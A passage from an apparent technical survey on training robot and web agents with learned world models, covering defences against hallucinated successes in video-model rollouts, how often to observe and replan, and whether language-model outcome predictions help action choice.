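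This can easily introduce errors into the policy, because the judge may reward a grasp that would fail in reality. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines three defences against such false successes.

One way to limit drift is to give the video model the first real frame, along with the four most recent frames, every time it generates more. On 512-frame rollouts, removing the first frame raised a standard measure of the distance between generated and real videos from 73.5 to 123.5. The scene tended to shift, and objects sometimes disappeared. Removing the training noise raised the distance only to 77.3. The first frame can show where the table and plate belong, but not whether the gripper is holding anything 20 seconds later. This measure also compares appearance, and the WorldOracle results showed how often a realistic video gets the outcome wrong.

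For each task, WoVR's developers also choose a point where the original policy typically has trouble, and start some rollouts from recorded frames just before it. The model then has to predict only the crucial grasp or release, instead of everything leading up to it. MBPO's branched rollouts limit error in the same way, but start from randomly chosen states.

The third defence brings back part of the collect-and-retrain loop. The researchers train the video model on 1,500 real attempts by the original policy and improve the policy inside it. They then collect 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, update the video model with them and continue training the policy. They repeat the collection only once, so nobody has to supervise a robot throughout training.

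Jiang and colleagues tested these choices on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The policy had first learned from one demonstration per task. The table gives its success rate, in per cent, on two groups of LIBERO tasks. The Spatial tasks vary where the objects are placed, and the Object tasks vary which objects are used.

| Training | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 63.6 | 36.4 |
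| Model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Model trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| Model updated with 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, no key-frame starts | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Full method | 84.2 | 80.8 |

Increasing the data to 2,500 attempts by adding 1,000 from the original policy raised the average success rate by only 1.7 points, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it by 6.7. The improved policy's attempts helped more because they showed what the current policy did. The training curves fit this explanation. Before the update, success in the imagined rollouts could keep rising while real success lagged behind, and afterwards the two moved more closely together.

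Starting from key frames added about three points on each group. Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error for these results, so part of that difference could be chance.

Across all four LIBERO groups, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these defences, reached 50.9%. Training directly on the same 2,500 attempts, with no world model, reached 44.6%. WoVR's video model is also about four times the size of WMPO's, so the defences may not account for the whole difference between the two methods' scores. On a physical Franka arm, success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, and on a less precise AgileX arm it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%.

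### Discounting doubtful successes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, build on WoVR's video model but leave it unchanged during training. They add a network that examines each group of eight generated frames and gives it a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. The method then reduces the reward:

R̂ = (1 − αH) × R

With α = 0.3, an apparent success with H = 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1.

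To train the scoring network, Chen and colleagues generated videos from recorded actions and compared them with the real footage. The target score combines differences in content, depth and motion with a measure of image quality. In a test on 50 short clips that people had labelled, the network ranked a random hallucinated clip as more suspicious than a random accurate one 94% of the time. Image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so in this small test the accurate clips tended to look worse than the hallucinated ones.

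On three LIBERO groups, HaWMPO reached an average success rate of 63.7%, which was 15.0 points above the untuned policy, 6.9 above WMPO, and 2.8 above a version of WoVR that Chen and colleagues ran without the model update. These results aren't comparable with WoVR's published ones. On Object, for example, Jiang and colleagues' own version of WoVR without the update scored at least 76.2%, while Chen and colleagues' scored 49.6%, so the two teams' training set-ups must have differed in other important ways.

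The scoring network's benefit depends on the tasks. After 200 training steps with α fixed at 0.3, policies trained with the network scored 8.0 points higher on Spatial and 2.6 higher on Object than policies trained without it, but 2.4 lower on Goal, where tasks differ in what the robot has to achieve. Raising α to 1 brought the Goal score to 66.2%, 2.2 points higher than without the network. A developer would have to find the right α for each group of tasks by testing policies outside the model.

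The uneven results may be partly due to how the policy learns. HaWMPO runs eight imagined attempts at a time, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose seven attempts fail and the eighth is a hallucinated success. Cutting its reward from 1 to 0.7 shrinks both its lead over the average and the spread by 30%, so after the division it counts as much as before. The discount makes a difference only when a group contains several successes of different reliability. MOPO's penalty, by contrast, can push a doubtful success below a reliably predicted failure.

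On a physical G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the untuned policy. The three-attempt difference between HaWMPO and WoVR is too small to show which method is better.

### Correcting the model with human judgement

Pessimism keeps the policy away from places where the model is wrong, but doesn't correct the model. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to correct it without new recordings by asking people which of two predicted events is more realistic. Most people can't demonstrate how to drive a robot through a maze, but they can see that the robot shouldn't pass through a wall.

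People comparing imagined trajectories have to be asked which is more realistic, rather than which is more successful. If one imagined robot reaches the goal in three steps by going through a wall and another takes seven steps around it, a person asked which did better might choose the first, and training on that answer would reward exploiting the model's error.

For a single step, if the model assigns probability p to the realistic outcome and q to the unrealistic one, the predicted chance that a judge will prefer the realistic one is p/(p + q). If "stops at the wall" has a probability of 0.2 and "passes through" has 0.6, the predicted chance is 0.25. When the judge chooses "stops at the wall", training adjusts the model to move this chance closer to 1.

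A single answer contains much less information than a recorded transition. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they needed about a million answers for results comparable to those from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and selects questions about states where several networks disagree. In small mazes, 1,600 answers to these questions raised the share of correct predictions from 83.8% to 96.5%, while answers about random states raised it to 89.7%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 answers about random states made the model slightly worse, while RENEW's questions cut its error by about a third.

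These tests show that the method can work in principle, but a program that knew the true outcome gave all the answers, and real people would make mistakes. The main experiments also measured errors in the model, not whether policies trained inside it did better. If all the networks make the same error, their predictions won't differ, so RENEW is unlikely to request feedback on it. Even if it did request feedback on a locked door, a person looking at the image couldn't tell that the door ought to stay shut.

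### Whether a fixed model can stay valid

Dreamer 4 has produced the most impressive result so far from a fixed model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without letting it play the real game. It first learned to predict the video, then to copy the players' actions and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy in imagined rollouts. It was the first agent to learn from recordings alone how to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

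Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games. Its success on the earlier steps shows the value of imagined practice more clearly. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%. A policy that started from a large vision-language model and only copied the players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Imagined training also improved on Dreamer 4's own copying policy, with larger gains on the harder steps.

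Several features of its design limit the effect of model errors:

- **Stable video.** The model predicts clean frames directly, because the usual target for this type of video model left small errors that built up. With the usual target, the finished model's videos were about twice as far from real ones by the standard measure. The model also receives slightly noisy past frames, as in WoVR.
- **Balanced data.** The policy learns to copy from recordings that include a successful task, but the video model learns from a random sample of all play. Hafner and colleagues did this to avoid over-optimistic predictions.
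- **No hint of the goal.** The video model can't see which task the policy is attempting. Otherwise it might learn that a player who wants a diamond usually finds one, whatever the player does.
- **Real starting points.** Every imagined rollout begins from recorded play.
- **A pull towards human behaviour.** Training penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the players.

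Hafner and colleagues measured how some of these choices affect video quality, but not how much each one reduces exploitation. They also had people try to complete 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The players completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. This is a harder test than replaying recordings, because players could do things nobody in the recordings had done in that situation. The model's memory still covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

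A fixed model doesn't get worse as training goes on, but the policy may start to use parts of it that nobody has checked. How long the model stays valid therefore depends on how far the policy moves from the recordings. Dreamer 4 benefited from recordings that covered thousands of hours of varied play and from training that kept the policy close to them. Its model could also apply what it had learned about actions to parts of the game it had seen only on video. When Hafner and colleagues removed the action records for two of Minecraft's three dimensions but kept the video, the model retained 76% to 80% of the benefit of those records. When they removed the video as well, it predicted those dimensions poorly.

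WoVR's policy had learned from one demonstration per task, and the fixed model became less accurate as the policy changed substantially during training. A thousand new attempts were enough to narrow the gap between imagined and real success. HaWMPO's policy improved with a fixed model, but it was trained for only 200 steps, so the result is weak evidence about longer training.

A team that can't collect new data has to keep the policy near the recordings and accept less improvement. If occasional real trials are possible, the team should compare the policy's success rates in imagination and reality throughout training. When the imagined rate keeps rising and the real one doesn't, the team should use the current policy to collect the next recordings. Hafner and colleagues list small amounts of corrective real play as one promising next step for Dreamer 4.

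## Deciding how often to observe and replan

Even a well-trained model makes some wrong predictions, so an agent has to decide how long to act on its model's predictions before it observes the world again and replans. This interval is separate from rollout length, covered earlier, which sets how far ahead the agent imagines.

### Planning many steps and executing a few

The usual precaution is to execute only the first part of a plan, observe the result and plan again. This is called model predictive control. An agent might plan twelve steps ahead each time but execute only one or two of them. It plans the later steps mostly to predict where the early ones lead.

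Executing more steps of each plan before replanning saves computation, but it can quickly lower the reward. On one control task in *Acting upon Imagination* (2021), an agent that replanned at all 150 steps earned an average reward of −56.9. Executing two steps of each plan halved the number of plans and lowered the reward to −79.5. Executing ten steps lowered it to −97.4, and more than half of that total drop had already occurred at two steps.

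Observing and replanning are separate decisions. A robot can read its camera at every step and still follow its old plan, using the images only to check that the plan is on course. This often makes sense because reading a sensor usually takes far less time than searching for a new plan. An agent can also observe without judging whether its last action worked. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, treat that judgement as a separate ability and found that only 3 of 64 benchmarks test it explicitly. A high success rate on the other 61 may therefore be weak evidence that an agent would notice a failure.

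Many robot policies commit to several moves at once, called an action chunk. If a robot makes ten moves a second and executes a chunk of ten before its policy reads another image, it acts open loop for a second. Long chunks can make its movements smoother. Suppose a cup stands in the arm's way, and the training demonstrations pass it some on the left and others on the right. A policy that chooses afresh at every step might switch back and forth between the two, while a chunk commits the arm to one side. But if someone moves the cup just after the chunk begins, the arm continues on its original path and may hit the cup in its new place.

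Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* that the number of actions executed from each chunk plays the same role as the interval between replans. They also describe a partial remedy, ContactGuard, which forecasts the outcome of the chunk shortly before the gripper closes and stops the robot if failure looks likely.

### Weighing the cost of a look against drift

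A small model shows how the best interval depends on drift. It is an illustration, not a description of any real robot. Suppose the cost of the agent's belief error starts at zero after each look and grows by q with every unobserved step. A look, including any replanning that follows it, costs c in the same units. If the agent looks every n steps, the error costs are 0, q, 2q and so on up to (n − 1)q, which average q(n − 1)/2. The cost of the look is spread over n steps, so

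average cost per step = q(n − 1)/2 + c/n.

The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, q/2 − c/n², to zero gives a best interval near √(2c/q). With c = 8 and q = 1, that is four steps, at an average cost of 3.5, compared with 8 for observing at every step and 4.5 for observing every eight steps. If the error grows four times as fast (q = 4), the best interval falls to two steps.

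Because of the square root, a rough estimate of q is often good enough. In the first example, observing every three steps instead of every four raises the loss by only 5%, and observing every five raises it by 3%. Sensor noise doesn't change the best interval if every observation leaves the same small error, because that error adds the same amount to the loss of every schedule.

When errors grow faster than linearly, the best interval is shorter, and overly long intervals do much more harm. If the loss after k unobserved steps is k² instead of k, with c still 8, the best interval is three steps. An eight-step interval gives a loss of 18.5 per step, compared with 4.5 under linear growth.

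Irreversible actions need a separate rule, because the formula averages over many ordinary steps. Suppose a robot is about to pour solvent into a flask that it believes is empty. If there is a 5% chance that the flask isn't empty and a mistake would mean a loss of 200, the expected loss from pouring is 10. Looking first is worthwhile if it would reliably reveal the mistake at a loss of only 8, even if the robot looked one step ago.

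### What frequent replanning does in a pushing task

Zhang and colleagues ran an unusually well-controlled test of replanning schedules. In their simulation, a round pusher must slide a T-shaped block into a target position within 35 steps of 0.1 seconds each. An attempt succeeds if the block covers more than 95% of the target area. Three neural networks predict how the pusher and block will move, and the planner uses their average. It scores 32 candidate sequences of six actions, then samples new candidates around the best five and scores those. The researchers trained ten such models and tested each on the same 64 tasks.

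They also ran the planner with the simulator in place of the learned model, so its predictions were essentially exact. The table gives successes out of 64, and the middle column is an average over the ten models.

| Steps between replans | Learned model | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 60 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 51 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 43 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 42 |
| 6 | 12.9 | 24 |

With the learned model, replanning at every step solved twice as many tasks as replanning every four steps, and it did better for all ten models. It used 3.8 times as many replans per executed step. When the controller had to estimate positions from images, successes fell from 16.6 at the shortest interval to 9.6 at the longest, although results varied more between models.

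Frequent replanning helped even with the exact simulator, which leaves little or no prediction error to correct. As the last column of the table shows, the planner solved 18 fewer tasks with that simulator when it replanned every four steps instead of every step, about the same drop as with the learned model. This counts against the explanation that frequent replanning helps by correcting the model's errors before they build up. Replanning also runs another search, which can improve on what remains of the previous plan, and moves the six-action horizon forward, so the planner can consider pushes that were out of range before.

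To separate the effect of replanning frequency from that of search effort, Zhang and colleagues gave the four-step schedule about as much computation per step as the every-step schedule. When they used it to run eight rounds of improvement instead of two, the four-step schedule solved 34.2 tasks, compared with 33.7 for replanning at every step. When they used it to consider 128 candidates instead of 32, the four-step schedule solved only 23.5. Better search at each replan can therefore provide much of the benefit of replanning more often.

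The researchers had not planned the comparison with eight rounds, and its margin of error runs from 5.5 tasks worse to 6.7 tasks better. They also didn't try eight rounds at every step, which might have solved more tasks than either. Extra rounds are safe only if the planner isn't exploiting its model. In Tian and colleagues' Wall task, the plans became worse after 11 rounds.

Frequent replanning also helped little once the learned model no longer matched the world. In training, the block stopped almost as soon as the pusher did. Zhang and colleagues then made the table more slippery in four small stages. With replanning at every step, the number of tasks solved using the learned model fell from 33.7 to 23.0, 11.3, 5.0 and 4.0, while planning with the exact simulator still solved between 44 and 56. At the fourth stage, replanning every four steps worked about as well as replanning at every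 step. The planner could update the block's position from new observations, but the model still mispredicted where the block would slide next.

### How many steps of a language model's plan to execute

A language model that plans for a robot usually writes out subtasks, such as "pick up the apple" and "place it on the plate", and leaves the movements to other software. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that most such systems replan either after every action or only when an action fails, and that developers seldom justify the choice.

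The tests used four simulated tidying tasks and three models from 2025 (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick), with 50 starting arrangements for each of the 12 combinations. In all 12 combinations, an agent that replanned only after an action failed or its plan ran out put all the objects in place more often than one that never replanned. The difference was statistically significant in seven. Nothing in the scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so the benefit came from correcting the planner's own mistakes.

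Wang and colleagues then varied the control horizon, the number of actions the robot executes before the model writes a new plan. They compared horizons of two actions, half the task and the full task. At every horizon, a failed action also triggered a replan. The two-action horizon had the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its lead was significant in only two. They conclude that a shorter horizon is not meaningfully better.

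That may be a little too strong. With 50 trials per setting and success rates near one half, a difference must be at least about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. If all three horizons were equally good, a given one would come first in ten or more of 12 independent comparisons only about once in 1,800 times. The actual comparisons share tasks and models, so they aren't independent, but the pattern fits a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm.

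Showing the model its previous plan, along with which actions had worked, had a larger effect. This raised completion rates in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28.2% on average, and 13 of those gains were significant. Without the old plan, the model can make a new mistake each time it replans. If each new plan has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that every plan in a task is sound is 81% with two plans and 43% with eight.

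When the models reused the old plan, they introduced fewer new logical errors, but in 16 of the 24 comparisons they also corrected fewer existing ones. The previous plan made them more consistent, whether or not it was right. More capable planners may make fewer errors of both kinds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scenes in which people or other robots move things would favour shorter horizons.

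### Replanning when something looks wrong

An agent that replans at a fixed interval doesn't adjust to how much it drifts, although a robot arm may drift very little in empty space and a great deal on contact. With a trigger, the agent instead replans when some signal crosses a threshold. Control engineers distinguish event-triggered rules, which react to a new measurement, from self-triggered rules, which use the model to choose in advance when to replan next.

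An agent can replan in response to surprise, when an observation differs from what its plan predicted for that moment by more than a threshold. The threshold should depend on how much error the developers expect. If a model is typically 2 mm off in free movement and 15 mm off while pushing, a 10 mm gap is a warning during free movement but normal during pushing. *AdaReP* (2026) describes a rule that adjusts the threshold as the robot works, lowering it when the robot has recently strayed from its plan or when small actions have large effects, as when a robot pushes a door near its hinge. In 50 trials on a physical robot, this rule cut the planner's calls to its world model by over 80%, with performance comparable to replanning at every step.

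A saving like this doesn't prove that the trigger picks good moments, because a regular or even random schedule might save as much. Zhang and colleagues designed two controls to test this. The first replans at random moments, as often as the trigger does on average. The second reuses the trigger's replanning times from one task on another, which preserves the pattern of early and late replans but uses no information about the current task.

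The four triggers tested each also forced a replan after six steps. At the thresholds chosen in advance, none solved clearly more tasks than random timing, though some did at lower thresholds. The best was a surprise trigger set at the median error, which solved 27.1 tasks, compared with 22.2 for random timing. But swapping that trigger's schedules between tasks also solved 27.1. None of the 13 combinations of trigger and threshold solved clearly more tasks than its own swapped schedules.

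The likely reason is that the triggers replanned more in the first ten steps, when most successes occur. A schedule that replans often at first and less often later might do as well without a trigger, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test one. The result may also depend on the task. All the pushes were similar and nothing disturbed the block, so a surprise trigger had few unexpected events to detect.

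Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether adaptive timing beats a fixed schedule. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bøhn and colleagues, in which a controller learned when to replan while balancing a simulated pendulum on a cart. Replacing the learned timing with a fixed interval that used the same computation raised the cost by 35%. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Goh and colleagues, in which a rule based on the agent's state did better than fixed schedules in one setting, but no better or worse in others.

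**Model uncertainty.** An agent can also replan when several networks disagree about the next step. Unlike surprise, this disagreement can be detected before the agent acts. In the pushing study, the disagreement trigger solved 17.7 tasks at the preset threshold, compared with 17.6 for its borrowed schedules. The trigger brought the block slightly closer to the target on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

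Zhang and colleagues built a trigger that replanned when the model predicted that the pusher was about to touch or leave the block, since models tend to be least reliable around contact. The trigger fired on 88% of the steps where contact began or ended, but at the preset threshold it solved only 19.7 tasks, compared with 21.4 for random timing and 21.3 for borrowed schedules. Replanning where the model is weak doesn't guarantee a better plan, because the new plan comes from the same model.

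**Lack of progress.** A robot policy can estimate its progress on the current subtask, so that a larger planning model doesn't have to monitor it continuously. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to output a progress score between 0 and 1 with each action chunk, twice a second. When the score passes 0.90, the agent moves on to the next subtask. When the score stops rising, the agent calls the planning model for a new plan.

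On LIBERO-Long, LIBERO's group of multi-stage tasks, they compared this with having the planning model inspect the scene every five steps. The table leaves out the call that creates the first plan.

| Robot policy | Calls per episode, regular inspection | Calls per episode, progress trigger | Episodes with a replan | Success in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 109.5 | 1.99 | 40.8% | 47.1% |
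| OpenVLA-OFT | 58.2 | 0.30 | 12.2% | 34.4% |
| π0.5 | 57.2 | 0.23 | 11.4% | 61.4% |

The saving in calls is very large. The last column is harder to interpret, because episodes that need a new plan have already gone wrong, and some would probably fail under any schedule. It still shows that a timely trigger is not enough for recovery. The planning model also has to find a better plan, and the policy has to carry it out.

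An agent can observe regularly but replan only when what it sees affects the task. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha et al., 2026) describes a robot that observes the scene after each pick-and-place. When a new object becomes visible, the robot replans only if the task requires it to do something with the object that the current plan leaves out, or if the object blocks a place the plan needs. For example, it replans if a phone is lying where a mug has to go, but not if the phone is elsewhere on the table.

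In four simulated kitchen tasks, replanning for every new object took 5.5 planner calls per trial, while the selective rule took 4.2. Both succeeded 95% of the time. The robot also continues with unaffected actions while the planning model works, but this only cut its average wait for each correction from 127 to 118 seconds.

### What triggers miss

A trigger's reliability depends on the signal it uses. Lei and colleagues trained their progress score on each frame's position in time, so the first frame of a recorded subtask counts as 0 and the last as 1. The score therefore partly measures whether the movement looks nearly finished. If a gripper closes without grasping the object and the arm continues as usual, the score could keep rising. In one of their test runs, subtasks ended before the robot had achieved their physical goals, and the planning model had to detect the mismatch and command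 another attempt.

It is hard to tell how often episodes failed without the progress trigger firing, because the paper's two sets of figures don't seem to cover the same runs. For π0.5, 4.4% of all episodes were replanned and still failed, but its overall failure rate on LIBERO-Long in the main results is only 2.8%.

An agent that waits for a warning sign before replanning will miss some changes. If a robot opens a box and finds another mug to put away, a rule that replans only after failures would leave the mug out of the plan, because opening the box succeeded. A trigger based on disagreement between networks misses errors they all share. A trigger based on surprise can't reveal a better route, such as the shortcut in Sutton's maze, because an agent on the old path sees what it expects.

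Developers can limit the harm by setting a maximum interval, after which the agent replans regardless of the signal. They should also count how many replans the signal causes, because a trigger that seldom fires is close to a fixed schedule. At the preset threshold in the pushing study, surprise caused only 37% of the surprise trigger's replans, and the six-step limit forced the rest.

### When replanning is too slow

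Replanning at every opportunity would be ideal if planning were instant. In the pushing study, a normal plan took about 19 milliseconds and one with eight rounds took 77, both within the 100 milliseconds available per step. The simulation also applied each plan without delay. Language-model planners are often much slower, and their prompts grow as the agent adds past actions, failures and messages from other agents.

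*When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in three simulated settings where the agents completed every task. With no limits on replanning, 85.5% of planner calls in a navigation task missed a 2.5-second deadline. In a traffic task with eight agents, every call missed the same deadline, and the slowest 5% took at least 8.5 seconds. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel 85 metres in 8.5 seconds. The success rate did not reflect these delays because the tasks tolerated late plans.

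The BRACE controller sets a budget for each replanning call and limits how often calls can happen. A cooldown blocks new calls for a set number of steps after each one, and a commit window makes the agent follow a new plan for a minimum time before replacing it. Without such limits, a slow call can leave the agent acting on old information, which can cause another failure and another slow call. Repeated failures override the cooldown and the commit window so that the agent isn't stuck with a plan that clearly doesn't work. A separate component shortens the prompt by removing the text it rates least useful.

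With both parts in place, missed deadlines fell to 4.7% in the navigation and traffic tasks. In a harder task where robots have to pass a shoe, the full system succeeded 80% of the time. A single fixed plan and unlimited replanning both failed every time. On a physical arm picking up fruit, the success rate was 8% with a single plan, 24% with unlimited replanning and 40% with the full system, which also replanned less often (1.9 times per attempt instead of 3.4).

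These results support reducing the computation needed for each replan more clearly than improving when agents replan. In the navigation task, shortening the prompts without using the controller prevented most missed deadlines. Replanning also doesn't always help. In another navigation test, agents succeeded 53.3% of the time whether they never replanned, replanned without limits about 4.5 times per episode, or replanned with BRACE.

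### Skipping replanning with a guarantee

Sometimes an agent can work out in advance that its next observation won't change its decision. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) gives conditions under which the agent can then safely skip replanning. While the agent carries out its current action, the method calculates a lower and an upper bound on the value of each possible next action. The lower bound assumes that the agent will ignore some future observations, and the upper bound assumes that it will see the true state at some steps.

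The method has to widen these limits because the agent doesn't yet know what it will observe. It calculates a ratio, C, by dividing the smallest probability of any relevant observation, across the states the agent might reach, by the largest. It multiplies the lower limit by C and divides the upper limit by C. Suppose action A is worth between 10 and 11 on average and action B between 5 and 6. With C = 0.8, A is worth at least 8 and B at most 7.5, so A is best whatever the agent sees. With C = 0.5, A could be worth as little as 5 and B as much as 12, so the agent has to replan.

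Considering only the most likely observations can bring C closer to 1. The agent still observes after each action, and skips replanning only if the calculation covered what it observed. In a simulated tunnel, where the calculation covered the four most likely observations, the agent safely skipped 24% of its replans. Its average return was 231.3, compared with 235.7 without skipping.

The guarantee is that the agent takes the same action it would have chosen by replanning with the same model, so it doesn't protect against errors in that model. If the model leaves out the lock on a door, the agent may confidently skip a replan and push again. The proof also assumes exact limits, while the program estimates them from samples.

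### Choosing a schedule

No schedule was best in every setting, so developers need to test several on their own system. The evidence supports this order of work:

1. **Time each part.** Measure how long it takes to read the sensors, check the result and make a plan. Use the slowest 5% of plans as well as the average. If planning takes longer than one step, include the delay in every test.
2. **Observe more often than you replan.** If sensing is cheap, observe at every step and record the gap between prediction and observation. These records also give an estimate of q for the interval formula.
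3. **Protect irreversible actions.** List them in advance and require a fresh observation immediately before each one, whatever the schedule.
4. **Try fixed intervals first.** Start near √(2c/q), then test shorter and longer intervals on the same tasks. Count computation per executed step, because successful attempts end early and make the total per task misleading.
5. **Separate frequency from search.** Give the slower schedules the extra computation that frequent replanning would use, both as more candidates and as more rounds. For a language-model planner, also test whether showing it the previous plan helps.
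6. **Make a trigger prove its worth.** Try several thresholds, and compare each with random timing at the same rate and with the trigger's own schedules swapped between tasks. If it does no better than the swapped schedules, use a fixed pattern of the same shape.
7. **Set limits on both sides.** A maximum interval limits the damage from a missed trigger. If planning is slow, add a cooldown that repeated failures can override.
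8. **Disturb the agent.** Move an object, change the friction or delay a plan. If the agent replans more and more without recovering, shorter intervals won't help, and the model needs new data.

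## Letting a language model simulate outcomes before acting

Replanning after a bad step helps only if the agent can recover from that step, and a web agent often can't recover from submitting an order. It also rarely has a world model trained on the site it is using. Its language model, however, was trained on text about many websites, so developers prompt that model to predict what would happen if the agent clicked each button, and the agent uses the predictions to choose an action.

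### Propose, predict, score, act

A typical agent of this kind repeats four steps:

1. **Propose.** The language model reads the task and the current page, and suggests several actions.
2. **Predict.** For each action, a language model writes a short description of what would change.
3. **Score.** A language model rates how far each predicted result would advance the task.
4. **Act.** The agent takes the action with the highest score, observes the real result and starts again.

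Using one language model both to suggest actions and to predict their results goes back to RAP (Reasoning via Planning). *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested RAP on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. One prompt led the model to choose a move such as "pick up the orange block", and another led the same model to describe the new arrangement. Monte Carlo tree search explored promising sequences of moves more deeply while still trying neglected ones. RAP solved 64% of puzzles that needed two, four or six moves. When the model wrote out its reasoning without predicting the arrangement after each move, it solved almost none.

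RAP planned the whole solution without interacting with the environment. Blocksworld suits this unusually well, because the starting arrangement is fully known and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The program also listed the legal moves at each predicted state, so the model never had to judge whether a move was possible. In later experiments, language models often got this judgement wrong.

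*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to websites with an agent called WebDreamer. On one shopping site, WebDreamer compared clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. GPT-4o scored each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averaged the scores over several simulations. "Electronics" had the highest average, 0.8. WebDreamer performed best when it simulated one step ahead.

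WebDreamer raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, from 26.0% to 37.0%. It also gained about five or six percentage points on each of two other benchmarks. A rival method, which tries actions for real and backtracks from bad ones, did slightly better on test sites that the researchers hosted (26.2% against 23.6%). But it took 749 seconds per task on the classified-ads site, while WebDreamer took 184. To backtrack, it had to reset the site and repeat its earlier actions, which isn't possible with a real shop.

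The quality of the predictions seemed to matter. When a small untrained model wrote them and GPT-4o still did the scoring, the agent did no better than without simulation on two of the three benchmarks. After training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, the same small model came close to GPT-4o's results on the real websites. But unlike an ordinary web agent, WebDreamer also compares several candidate actions and reads a description of each before choosing, and either of these could help even if the predictions were worthless.

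### Replacing the predictions with placebos

Chen and Chen separated these effects by keeping the planner fixed and changing only the note beside each candidate action. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. They could mark every choice right or wrong because a planning program with access to every object's location computed the shortest solution from each state.

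The test used 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each offered four actions: the planner's choice, two other possible actions, and one that could not work at that moment, such as taking an object from a cupboard the agent had already left. Random guessing would be correct about 26% of the time. The same language model wrote the notes and rated each action from 1 to 9. The table gives each model's accuracy without notes, then the change in percentage points with each kind of note.

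| Note beside each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral filler of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Purpose of the action, no prediction | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Own predictions, swapped between actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True result, newly visible objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
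| True results, swapped between actions | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| True result, success and failure reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

The models clearly used the notes, because true results helped and misplaced ones did harm. Yet their own predictions made no measurable difference.

In one decision, Llama's task was to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The agent was standing at a bin and had just seen the CD in it. Without notes, Llama scored the best action, taking the CD, at 7.34, and scored going to the bin, where the agent already was, at 6.82. Llama then predicted that going to the bin would mean arriving there and seeing the CD. With that prediction as a note, the score for this useless move rose to 7.47, higher than the score for taking the CD. When the note instead gave the game's actual response, "Nothing happens," the score for going to the bin fell to 5.04.

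### Imagining that impossible actions succeed

Llama's error at the bin is typical. It predicted success for 86% of the actions that could not work, including every attempt to go where the agent already was and 95% of attempts to move an object the agent wasn't holding. Its predictions mostly described what the action was meant to achieve. Qwen and Gemma predicted success for only 25% and 27% of the actions that could not work, though Gemma was wrong about 98% of attempts to go where the agent already was.

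All three models were also poor at predicting which objects an action would reveal, but those errors mattered much less than errors about whether the action would work. When Llama correctly predicted whether each of the four candidate actions would work, its predictions raised its accuracy by 10.7 points. When a model got even one of the four wrong, its predictions lowered its accuracy on average, and this was true of all three models.

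Qwen and Gemma gained nothing for a different reason. Even without notes, they chose an impossible action in only 3.7% and 2.6% of decisions, so there were few bad choices for a warning to prevent. Their warnings were also most reliable when they already ranked the impossible action last and so least needed a warning. Qwen predicted the failure in 84% of these cases, but in only 62% of the others.

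A prediction can help when it comes from a stronger model than the one choosing the action. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, while Llama's predictions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points. Asking a model to check an action's preconditions before predicting its result was less useful. It cut Llama's rate of false success predictions from 86% to 32%, but Llama then predicted failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked, and its accuracy didn't improve.

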